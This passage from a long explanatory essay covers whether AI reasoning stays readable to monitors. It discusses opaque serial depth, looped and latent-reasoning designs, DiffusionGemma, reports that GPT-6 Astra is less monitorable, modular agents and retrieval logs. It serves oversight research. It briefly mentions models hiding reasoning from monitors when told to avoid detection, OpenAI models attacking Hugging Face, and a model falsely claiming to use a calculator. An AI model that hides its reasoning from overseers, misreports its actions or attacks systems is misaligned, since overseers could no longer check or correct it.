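The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding up $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, so making a layer a thousand times wider adds only about ten steps to each sum. Adding more layers increases the depth much faster.

The same function can often be computed in several ways, some with longer chains than others. The definition therefore uses the shortest:

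$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit, or network of elementary operations, that computes the function $f$, and $P$ is any path through it. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input would make any model look shallow.

Nobody knows how to find the shortest circuit for a real model. Researchers instead take a known circuit, usually the model's own program, and count the steps along its longest path. The true depth can't be greater than that, so all published figures are upper bounds.

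Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat every token in a language model as a readable step, so they restart the count at each one. A model that writes a 10,000-token solution performs a very long computation in total, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single forward pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, they calculated bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The bound is only about 2.6 times as high for the larger model, even though it has 27 times as many weights.

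Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, offers some reason to expect shallow models to plan badly without writing. If certain widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, including a standard planning problem in which an agent chooses a series of actions with partly random outcomes. But these results concern how the required depth grows as problems get larger, so they don't determine how far ahead a model with a depth of 11,662 can plan.

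### Which steps count as readable

A model's depth depends heavily on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a step does. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that step alone. The other is to check whether training pushed the output at that step towards human language.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, develop the training-based approach into a set of rules. They worked at Redwood Research and wanted a measure that developers could apply before training a model. A step counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

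- The model first learned to produce its output at that step by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The output contains only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a known function. Rows of activations and newly invented tokens don't qualify.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.

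Developers also must not backpropagate through the reasoning tokens during training. Backpropagation works backwards through a network to calculate how each number should change to improve the result. If it ran through the reasoning tokens too, training could turn them into whatever was most useful to the next step, regardless of what they mean in English.

These rules exclude some designs that appear readable. Suppose a developer used a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's activations into English after every pass and back into activations for the next. A reader would see sentences at every step, but training would have optimized them to reproduce activations, so they could become an arbitrary code. Sheffield and colleagues count such a design as opaque throughout.

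The rules also don't depend on whether anyone can actually read the text, which is an obvious weakness. If ordinary reinforcement learning led the scheduling agent to write "qrs rst rs z s", those tokens would still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a rule that required clean English would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look clean, which might make it less faithful to the model's computation.

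Their estimate for a standard transformer is

$$\text{depth} \approx L \times (4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of each token's row of numbers, $S$ is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 60 layers, rows of 8,192 numbers and a context of 262,144 tokens. Since 8,192 is $2^{13}$ and 262,144 is $2^{18}$, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 18 + 17 = 87 steps, and the whole model has a depth of 60 × 87 = 5,220. Doubling the context would add just 60 steps and doubling the width 240, while doubling the number of layers would add another 5,220.

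The depth figures from the two papers are not comparable. For the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues let a single operation be any function of two numbers, so they can merge steps that the earlier paper counts separately. They suggest that a company with a secret architecture report its depth as a multiple of some public model's, calculated the same way.

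By this measure, depth has grown slowly, rising among open-weight models with roughly the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If companies keep multiplying their training compute by five each year, and the number of active weights grows with the square root of compute, then depth will grow by a factor of $5^{1/8}$, or about 1.22, per year and double in three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

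Some of the measured depth is an artefact. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from repeatedly normalizing, or rescaling, a small table of numbers. Each normalization takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can hardly contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. A large depth is therefore at most a warning that a model might reason without writing, since the operations in the longest chain may be trivial.

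### Looped, recurrent and latent-reasoning models

If the 60-layer model were a looped transformer that ran through its layers four times for each token, its depth would be 4 × 5,220, or about 20,900. Extra loops increase a model's depth without adding weights. A looped model is not necessarily unusually deep, though, since 60 layers used twice have about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers.

A looped transformer is much more opaque if its loops share one store of activations. In a standard transformer, the activations stored for earlier tokens can feed only into higher layers. With a shared store, an early loop for a new token can use what a late loop computed for the previous token. The model can then carry information from late loops back to early ones without writing it down, so the depth of its unwritten computation grows with every token.

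Latent-reasoning models drop the text between steps. In Coconut, a design from researchers at Meta, the model feeds the activations from its last layer into its first layer as the next input, without choosing a token. A thousand such steps in the 60-layer model would give a depth of 1,000 × 5,220, or about 5.2 million. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from 2026, passes activations back to the start and writes text at the same time. A reader would see ordinary reasoning text, but the activations would form a second channel alongside it. Each token would add as much depth as a Coconut step, so if that channel ran through all 262,144 tokens of the context, the depth would be about 1.4 billion.

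The table applies the same estimate to these and other designs. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | What one step passes to the next | How opaque depth grows | 60-layer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Tokens | $L(\log S + \log d)$ | 5,220 |
| Looped transformer | Activations between loops, then a token | Loops × one pass | About 20,900 with 4 loops |
| Recurrent network | Tokens and a hidden row of numbers | $(L + S)\log d$ | Grows with every token |
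| Coconut | Activations | Latent steps × one pass | About 5.2 million with 1,000 steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Tokens and activations | Tokens × one pass | About 5.2 million after 1,000 tokens |
| Diffusion model that passes on only tokens | A draft of the text | One pass | About 5,220 |
| Diffusion model that also passes on activations | A draft and activations | Revisions × one pass | About 250,000 with 48 revisions |
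| Any model with opaque persistent memory | Stored activations | No limit | No limit |

Recurrent networks carry a hidden row of numbers from each token to the next. At each step, a path through such a network can go up one layer or along to the next token, which is why the formula adds $L$ and $S$ instead of multiplying them. Some popular designs of this kind, such as Mamba, are less opaque than they look, because the same result can be computed for all tokens in parallel with a much shorter chain of steps, and the definition counts the shortest chain. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately more opaque than a standard transformer.

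Opaque persistent memory is the extreme case. An agent could store activations after one task, load and process them further in the next, and store the result. Each stored item can then build on all the earlier ones without any readable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that there is no limit on the depth of this computation based on the model's size or input length. Plain-text notes do not add to that depth, even over thousands of tasks.

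It is hard to check from outside how many consecutive steps a model can compute without writing them down. When Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, compacts a long conversation, it can keep an encrypted item, and users can't tell whether that item contains text or activations. Text would leave the number of unwritten steps unchanged, while activations would increase it with every compaction.

Depth measures what a model's design allows, regardless of how the trained model uses it. Developers can train a standard transformer to do, in one forward pass, several reasoning steps it used to write out, so it writes less with the same depth.

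### DiffusionGemma

The choice of what to count as readable matters most for DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model from Google. Ordinary language models write one token at a time, while DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it reads as text. For longer text, it adds the finished block to the prompt and starts another.

Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes on the current draft and one extra row of numbers for each position in the block:

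$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e_v$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and $e_v$ is the row of numbers that normally represents that token. The result is a blend of all the tokens the model is considering, weighted by their probabilities. The draft might show "Tuesday" at a position where the blend also contains a good deal of "Thursday".

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth both ways in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* If the blends are unreadable, the opaque chain runs through all the revisions of a block, up to 48, and the bound is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If people can read what passes between revisions, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. The ratio of 28.6 is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops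 after 12 to 16 revisions, which would lower it to roughly 7 to 10.

To find out which assumption is better, the researchers removed most of the information from the blends. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the eight likeliest tokens and spread the rest evenly. In another version, they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. In answers to 800 user prompts, most of the tokens above the 3% threshold matched or resembled the final text at or near that position, so the blends seem to consist largely of guesses about which word goes where.

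Sheffield and colleagues still consider DiffusionGemma highly opaque, because the blends are not tokens and training could shape them in any useful way. They also expect this kind of inspection to work less well as models grow.

The lower ratio seems fair for the model Engels and colleagues tested. The eight-token limit shows that the model didn't need further hidden information for those tasks. It is less certain whether it uses more on other tasks, and the researchers warn that the result may not carry over to other models. DiffusionGemma's blends stay close to ordinary tokens because of how the model computes them, and heavy reinforcement learning might change how it uses them. Researchers therefore need to test whether the figure of 1.1 holds for each new model after it is trained.

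The reasoning can be hard to follow even when the drafts are readable, because any token can change at any revision, and words near the end of a block can influence words near the beginning. In some cases the model reasoned out of order. But when Engels and colleagues ran standard monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4.

The bounds need some caution because the automatic calculator measures a program as written, so a high figure may partly reflect the programming. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the calculator gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, also a mixture-of-experts model, and only 13,750 for the ordinary Gemma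 4 31B.

### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became public in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and reading their written reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. Other critics worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

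Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI had not published the design. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treated it as a rumour and questioned whether looping was related to hidden reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper asked developers to publish monitorability results, and suggested that they document any decision to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor.

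OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The overview summarizes OpenAI's longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers monitorability under ordinary conditions and an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

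The dispute is about what caused the decline. Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model. If that is right, Astra is nothing like a version of Coconut with a thousand latent steps. But a model as deep as GPT-4 could run through all its layers twice and still be within that limit.

But the comparison with GPT-4 leaves out the models in between. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. At the usual growth rate, a factor of 1.22 per year, an increase that large would take three to six years. They say the cause of the decline is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

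Greater depth could explain why a model can compute more without writing it down. It is a poorer explanation for why a model leaves something out of the reasoning it does write, which may have more to do with training. The change OpenAI reports is an omission of this kind, so looping is unlikely to be the full explanation, though it may be part of it. Isolating its effect would require training two models that differ only in looping.

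### Better models need to write less

OpenAI published a broader study in November 2026, with Pachocki among its senior authors. It examined how different stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies for monitorability.

A model's ability to reason without writing improved with some changes of architecture and also with lower perplexity after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

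$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{<i})}\right)^{1/N}$$

A model that gave every actual next token in a text a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models that predict the text better have lower perplexity. It makes sense that perplexity is connected with reasoning, because people often write down a conclusion without the steps that led to it. To predict that conclusion well, a model may have to work it out within a single forward pass.

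This partly supports Pachocki. Developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so a ban on looping would not stop models from computing more without writing it down. The evidence doesn't rule out a role for the architecture, though, since OpenAI's own study lists architectural changes among the causes. The study's summary gives no breakdown of the causes for Astra.

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over this text, but newer models can shape it more when asked. OpenAI concludes from the two trends that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

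The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies before release, has reached a similar conclusion. In May 2026 it predicted that the properties that let people oversee AI systems would weaken unless developers acted. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several of these properties in the institute's tests and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected.

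One of the tests gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models the institute had tested before. These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model takes. Nobody has established how depth translates into difficulty, so the sevenfold rise doesn't mean that the model became seven times deeper.

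The rise affects how far METR's results apply to newer models. METR tested models from 2025, and a clue that forced those models to write out their steps may no longer force a model like Astra to write anything. A developer who relies on a dangerous plan showing up in the text would have to check that each new model still can't make that plan without writing.

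## What it means to separate language, memory and control

Developers who can't count on a model to write out its reasoning could try to depend less on that text by giving some of an agent's four jobs (interface, memory, planning and control) to components other than the language model, and recording what each component does. But people call many kinds of systems modular, including some in which one model still does nearly everything, so the term needs a test for which systems qualify.

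### Three tests for a module

Take an assistant that handles appointments at a clinic. A patient has told it that she can't come on Tuesdays. If the assistant has a separate memory for such facts, that memory should pass three tests:

1. It has its own stored state. The fact sits in a definite place and stays there until something changes it.
2. It communicates through a defined interface. Other components can read or change the fact only by sending certain kinds of request, which a log can record.
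3. An engineer can replace it or examine it alone. She can query the memory without running the rest of the assistant, or swap in a different one.

The stored state can be small. For a program that checks bookings, it may be just a list of rules. The word "only" in the second test matters because if the component that picks the slot also receives the patient's whole conversation, it may take the fact from there. The memory's log would then no longer show everything the choice was based on.

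Two long-running research systems, ACT-R and Soar, pass all three tests. Both are cognitive architectures, general designs for the parts of a mind and how they work together. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes modules that run independently, each with its own memory and processing. They exchange information through buffers, fixed areas that can hold a search request, the item it returned, and a status such as "busy", "success" or "failure". The agent's rules can read this status but can't change it. A language model, by contrast, can write that it checked the patient's record when it hadn't, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator.

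### Degrees of separation

The table lists five ways to divide up the clinic assistant's work, from the weakest separation to the strongest.

| Degree | At the clinic | Own stored state | Defined interface | Replace or examine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled passages in one text | The model writes under the headings "Memory", "Plan" and "Check" | No | No | No |
| Several prompts to the same model | One call lists the patient's constraints, another picks a slot, a third reviews it | Only during each call | Yes, if each call receives only what the others send it | In part, because all the calls use the same weights |
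| A model inside ordinary code | A program saves the constraints, calls the model to pick a slot, and makes the booking | Yes, in the program | Yes | The program, yes |
| Separately trained components | A second network, trained only to find relevant records | Yes, at least its weights | Usually | Yes, but its workings are hard to read |
| Non-neural components | A database holds the constraints, and a solver searches for slots that satisfy them | Yes | Yes | Yes, and people can read its workings |

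Headings alone do very little to separate language, memory and control. The same forward passes produce the text under all of them, and the model may have chosen a slot long before it writes anything under "Check".

Separating a system into components helps less than it seems to if the components are trained together. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* discusses architectures whose modules are all neural networks, trained together end to end. These modules may exchange activations, which people can record but not easily interpret.

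Most real systems mix these degrees. An assistant might keep its facts in a database and leave everything else to a language model, so it makes more sense to apply the tests to each job than to the whole system.

### Three hard cases

Many large models contain mixture-of-experts layers, each of which has several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. These experts are not modules in the sense that would help an inspector. Each has its own weights, but it keeps no record of what it did for earlier tokens, and it receives and returns only activations. An engineer can disable an expert, but she can't read the patient's constraints from it. Developers adopted the design mainly for efficiency and usually don't give an expert a particular job.

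It is harder to judge whether two agents are separate when they share the same weights. Suppose one proposes a slot and the other reviews it. Each has its own context, a program can log the messages they exchange, and an engineer could replace either one with a different model. They can pass all three tests and still be a poor check on each other, because whatever led the first to overlook the word "Tuesday" may also affect the second. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) would count them as parts of one agent if their prompts depend on each other, and as two agents if each is useful on its own.

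The last case is a vector database that only the model queries. It stores passages of text, each with a row of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages whose rows are closest to the query's. It passes the tests, because anyone can read the passages and repeat a query. Sumers and colleagues would call it part of the agent if only the agent can write to it, and part of the environment if outsiders can change it without warning, as they can with Wikipedia. Either way, only the storage is separate, because the model still decides what to look up and often what to save. A reader of the database can confirm that the assistant saved "prefers Tuesdays", but not that the patient said so.

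### From Soar to language agents

The idea of building a mind from separate parts is much older than language models. The cognitive architecture Soar grew out of production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019).

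Soar keeps its current situation in working memory, as items such as `(patient ^unavailable Tuesday)`. In each cycle, some rules propose actions that fit the situation, others rank the proposals, and Soar selects one and carries it out. A rule at the clinic might reject any slot on a day when the patient is unavailable. If no proposal is valid, or several tie, Soar records the reason for the impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. An inspector could in principle trace a booking back to the rules that proposed it and the items those rules matched.

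Soar-like systems lost popularity in AI because they needed many handwritten rules and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. Language models need neither. Sumers and colleagues therefore proposed CoALA, a framework that puts a language model at the centre of a cognitive architecture. It divides an agent's memory into four kinds:

- Working memory holds what the agent needs now, such as the patient's request and the free slots. It is a data structure that lasts between calls to the model, and the program builds each prompt from part of it.
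- Episodic memory holds past events, such as the patient's call in March.
- Semantic memory holds facts, such as that she can't come on Tuesdays.
- Procedural memory holds the agent's know-how, which consists of the model's weights and the program's code.

A CoALA agent also works in cycles. In the planning stage, it retrieves memories and reasons about them to propose one or more actions, then evaluates these actions and selects one. It then carries out the selected action, which may be external, like booking a slot, or may write something to long-term memory. The result becomes input for the next cycle.

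CoALA is a vocabulary for describing agents, and an agent can fit it without passing the three tests. One example, an early agent called ReAct, has no episodic or semantic memory, and its model reasons and then acts without a separate evaluation step. Sumers and colleagues also imagine a future model that simulates all the memories and the decision cycle in its own neurons. Such a model would have no database to query or log to read, though they suggest that CoALA might still help people interpret it.

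The division of procedural memory into weights and code is the most useful part for an inspector. People can read code, but it handles only the situations its programmer anticipated. Weights can also handle new situations, but they are hard to interpret. Much of designing a modular agent is choosing which decisions to put in code and which to leave to the weights.

*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system controlled by Soar, a rule-based architecture. Soar consults a language model only when its own knowledge is insufficient, then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule so it can handle similar cases without the model. Anyone can read the rule later, but its quality still depends on the model's answer, and it doesn't explain how the model arrived at that answer.

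### The argument from the brain

Some researchers argue for separating language from other abilities because the human brain does. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence of three kinds:

- Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, can still do mathematics, reason about cause and effect, and work out what others believe.
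- In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that process language are largely silent during arithmetic, logic and the reading of computer code. Other areas are active instead.
- Some people have nearly normal language but impaired reasoning, for instance after certain brain injuries.

The aphasia evidence is the most important, because a scan can show that an area is active without showing that a task depends on it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that pictures of events activated the language areas of healthy people, though less than sentences did. Yet two people with extensive damage to those areas understood such pictures as well as healthy people did, even though neither could name a single picture aloud. They still understood many individual words, so they were not entirely without language.

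Other patients fit the theory less well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* tested whether patients could work out how to sort cards. About 70% of them found at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severely impaired language did. Patients whose main difficulty was grammar often did well, which suggests that people can reason without grammar, but perhaps not without word meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues reasonably respond to such results that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, so a single patient who reasons well without language is better evidence than many who have lost both abilities. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites newer work with aphasia patients that also found logical reasoning to be independent of language.

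The theory still has opponents. Watumull replies in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. Others object to its reliance on brain scans. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can help with some tasks, though they know of no task that requires them.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to AI. It distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Choosing "are" over "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes formal competence, while working out who moved the keys takes functional competence, which in people draws on other parts of the brain. The paper finds language models good at the first and patchy at the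 second, and suggests that models would need separate mechanisms for each, either built in by designers or produced by training.

Their evidence of patchy reasoning is badly out of date because it came from models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Even Tenenbaum (2026), who favours separate components, reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult American mathematics contest in December 2025, so built-in separation is evidently not necessary for such a score.

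Training may produce some separation anyway. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found only partial signs of it in five models. The parts used for grammar and the parts used for reasoning overlapped little, but so did the parts used for different grammatical tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer division in six larger models. They compared pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to estimate which neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks. Replacing those neurons' activations with ones from the other problem in the pair reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same broad kind (language, formal, physical or social reasoning), but by only 2.5% on tasks of a different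 kind.

When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, so fluent text is not evidence that the underlying reasoning works. The specialized neurons do not qualify as modules under the three tests. A researcher can disable them, but they have no interface or log, and finding them takes the same kind of analysis as any other study of activations.

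The usual objection to the argument from the brain is that human anatomy doesn't settle how people should build machines. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) make this point in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, although they also want separate memory modules. Brains evolved under constraints such as limited energy, so copying them may be a mistake. Han and colleagues partly answer this objection, since nothing in a language model's training penalizes it for using more neurons, yet a similar division appeared. The division may help keep different computations from interfering with each other. That is a reason to expect specialization inside a model, but it doesn't show that engineers need to impose it from outside.

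More importantly, the brain evidence concerns ability rather than the explanations an inspector cares about. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, Nisbett and Wilson's subjects had separate systems for language and reasoning, yet they still gave wrong accounts of why they had changed their opinions. The separation didn't make their accounts accurate, because nobody could read what passed between the systems. Wheeler and Jeunen make the better case for modular AI, on engineering grounds. They argue that it offers clearer boundaries, behaviour that is easier to interpret, and parts that engineers can upgrade one at a time. They accept that the parts are harder to coordinate and that errors can spread from one to the next.

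The language model's role in the system also affects how easily an inspector can check the reasoning. Tenenbaum describes a design in which the language model translates a conversation into a probabilistic program, code that states what might be true and how likely it is, and the program does the reasoning. An inspector could read and rerun that program. Buckner would instead have the language model serve as inner speech, the silent self-talk that may help people plan and stay on task. Language would then coordinate the other modules, and an inspector would again need to know whether the words reflect the system's internal computation.

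### A booking on the wrong day

In March, the clinic's patient writes that Tuesdays are no good because she looks after her grandson. In June, she asks to move an appointment from Thursday to the following week, and the assistant books her in for Tuesday at 10:00. An inspector wants to know which of four things went wrong:

- The assistant never stored the fact.
- It stored the fact but didn't retrieve it.
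- It had the fact available when it chose the slot, but ignored it.
- It took the fact into account, but something else overrode it, such as a doctor's instruction to see her that week when only Tuesday was free.

Suppose first that the assistant is a single-model agent that keeps earlier conversations in its context or in a notes file.

In the modular version, a language model turns the patient's messages into database entries. When she asks for a new appointment, a program looks up her constraints and sends them to another language model, the planner, which proposes a slot. A checker compares the slot with the constraints. The controller books the slot only if it passes this check or a listed exception applies. Each component logs what it receives and sends.

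| What went wrong | Single-model agent | Modular system |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | Clear if the saved context and notes are complete and lack the fact. Unclear if part of the context is an encrypted summary. | The database has no entry, and its log shows whether there ever was one. |
| Not retrieved | Clear if the fact was in a notes file that the model never opened. If it was in the context, no ordinary log shows whether the model used it. | The log shows what the program looked up and what came back. |
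| Ignored | The reasoning may not mention Tuesdays, but that would also be true if the model had weighed the fact and left it out of the text. | The log shows that the planner received the fact and proposed Tuesday anyway. It also shows whether the checker ran and what it returned. |
| Overridden | The reasoning may mention the doctor's instruction, which may or may not be what decided it. | The log shows the checker's objection and the exception that the controller applied. |

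The single-model agent does reasonably well in the first row, because ordinary logs of its context are enough. The modular system has its biggest advantage in the last two rows, where an inspector of the single-model agent would have to trust its written reasoning.

She can also test the parts separately. If she suspects the planner, she can send it the same constraints and free slots a hundred times and count how often it proposes a Tuesday. With the single-model agent, she could add the patient's sentence next to the new request and rerun the whole agent. That would show whether the sentence can change the booking, but not at which stage the original wording was lost.

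The modular logs show where the mistake happened, but not always why. If the planner had the constraint and still proposed Tuesday, the cause is as uncertain as it would be with any other language model. That uncertainty matters less here, because the checker should have caught the mistake, and the inspector can read the checker's rules.

The four possibilities omit a fifth, which is that the database entry itself is wrong. The database might list Thursday as a day the patient can't come because the model that wrote the entry confused the day the patient had ruled out with the day of an existing appointment. The system would then book the wrong day even though every later component worked correctly. The inspector could find the error by comparing the entry with the patient's message, but if she wanted to know why the model wrote "Thursday", she would face the same kind of question as with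 a single-model agent.

The database also can't store a fact that its designers didn't include a field for. If the patient had written that she can't manage stairs, and the database had fields only for days and times, the modular system would have lost this information at the start. A single model with the whole conversation in its context might have used it to book a room on the ground floor.

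## Separate memory

Suppose the file the agent deleted was an old invoice, and the company has a rule that staff must keep invoices for seven years. An investigator will want to know whether the agent had this rule and whether the rule affected its decision. How much she can find out depends on where the system keeps such facts. There are four possibilities:

- The model's weights may hold a general version of the rule, learned in training.
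- The rule may be text in the context, for instance in the user's instructions.
- It may be a readable external record, such as a row in a database.
- It may be somewhere in opaque stored activations, which are numbers that software saves at one step and feeds back into the model later without turning them into text.

| | Weights | Text in the context | Readable external record | Opaque stored activations |
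|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an item | Nobody can directly, though anyone can question the model | Anyone with the saved context | Anyone with access | Nobody can directly, though probes may detect some contents |
| Edit it | Developers, through more training that may alter other facts | Whoever controls the harness | Anyone with permission to write | Developers can change the numbers, but can't easily pick out one fact |
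| Delete it | Developers, with the same side effects | Whoever controls the harness | Anyone with permission, one entry at a time | Developers can discard the whole store or restore an old copy |
| Date it | Only to before the end of training | By its place in the sequence | To the minute, if the database keeps times | Only by when software saved the whole store |
| What an inspector can establish | How the model tends to answer | What the model received | What the record said at the time, who wrote it and whether the agent retrieved it | Whether the agent behaves differently without the store |

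A database that records times would show whether a rule existed when the agent acted. If a manager added the rule the day after the deletion, the agent could not have broken it. Removing a record from the database does not remove any copy that the agent has already read into its context.

### What a retrieval log can prove

An external record can affect the model only after software has put it into the context. This usually takes three steps, followed by a fourth inside the model:

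1. Query: the agent's current task, such as clearing out old invoices, becomes a search request. A small network turns the request into a row of numbers, $q$.
2. Match: the software compares $q$ with a row $m$ for each record, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}$$

   The rows (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

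3. Insertion: the software copies the best few matches into the context.
4. Use: the model runs, and its forward passes may or may not draw on the inserted text.

Ordinary software carries out the first three steps, so a log of them can be complete. It can prove that the agent received the rule about invoices before it deleted the file. The fourth step happens in the model's activations, which the log doesn't record.

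The agent's answer often doesn't show which source it used either, because the weights may hold the same fact as the record. Researchers therefore insert false documents and check whether the answer follows them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Each question came with a false statement, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. In one version, the model saw only the statement and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user cited a new source that disagreed. In a further test with 100 questions, the models were told which source to trust. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false statement.

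| | Statement alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

A retrieval log would look the same in all four columns, since the model received the false statement every time. To judge whether a model was likely to use a document, an inspector would also need the instructions, the earlier conversation and some idea of how familiar the subject was. After Claude had given its own answer, it followed the false statement for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known.

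The models lacked many of these facts to begin with. Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly without a document, so following the statement often didn't mean giving up a correct answer. In a related test, though, it gave up its own answer about as often when that answer had been right (93.2%) as when it had been wrong (95.4%).

Looking inside the network may not reliably show whether an answer came from the context or the weights. Some researchers identified attention heads, the units that carry out attention, that seemed to favour one or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work (2026) in which these heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict between the two sources.

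Li and colleagues reported that result in 2025. The 2026 paper cites it as a reason to doubt that adjusting a single head can reliably steer a model towards either source.

### Records and citations that may not matter

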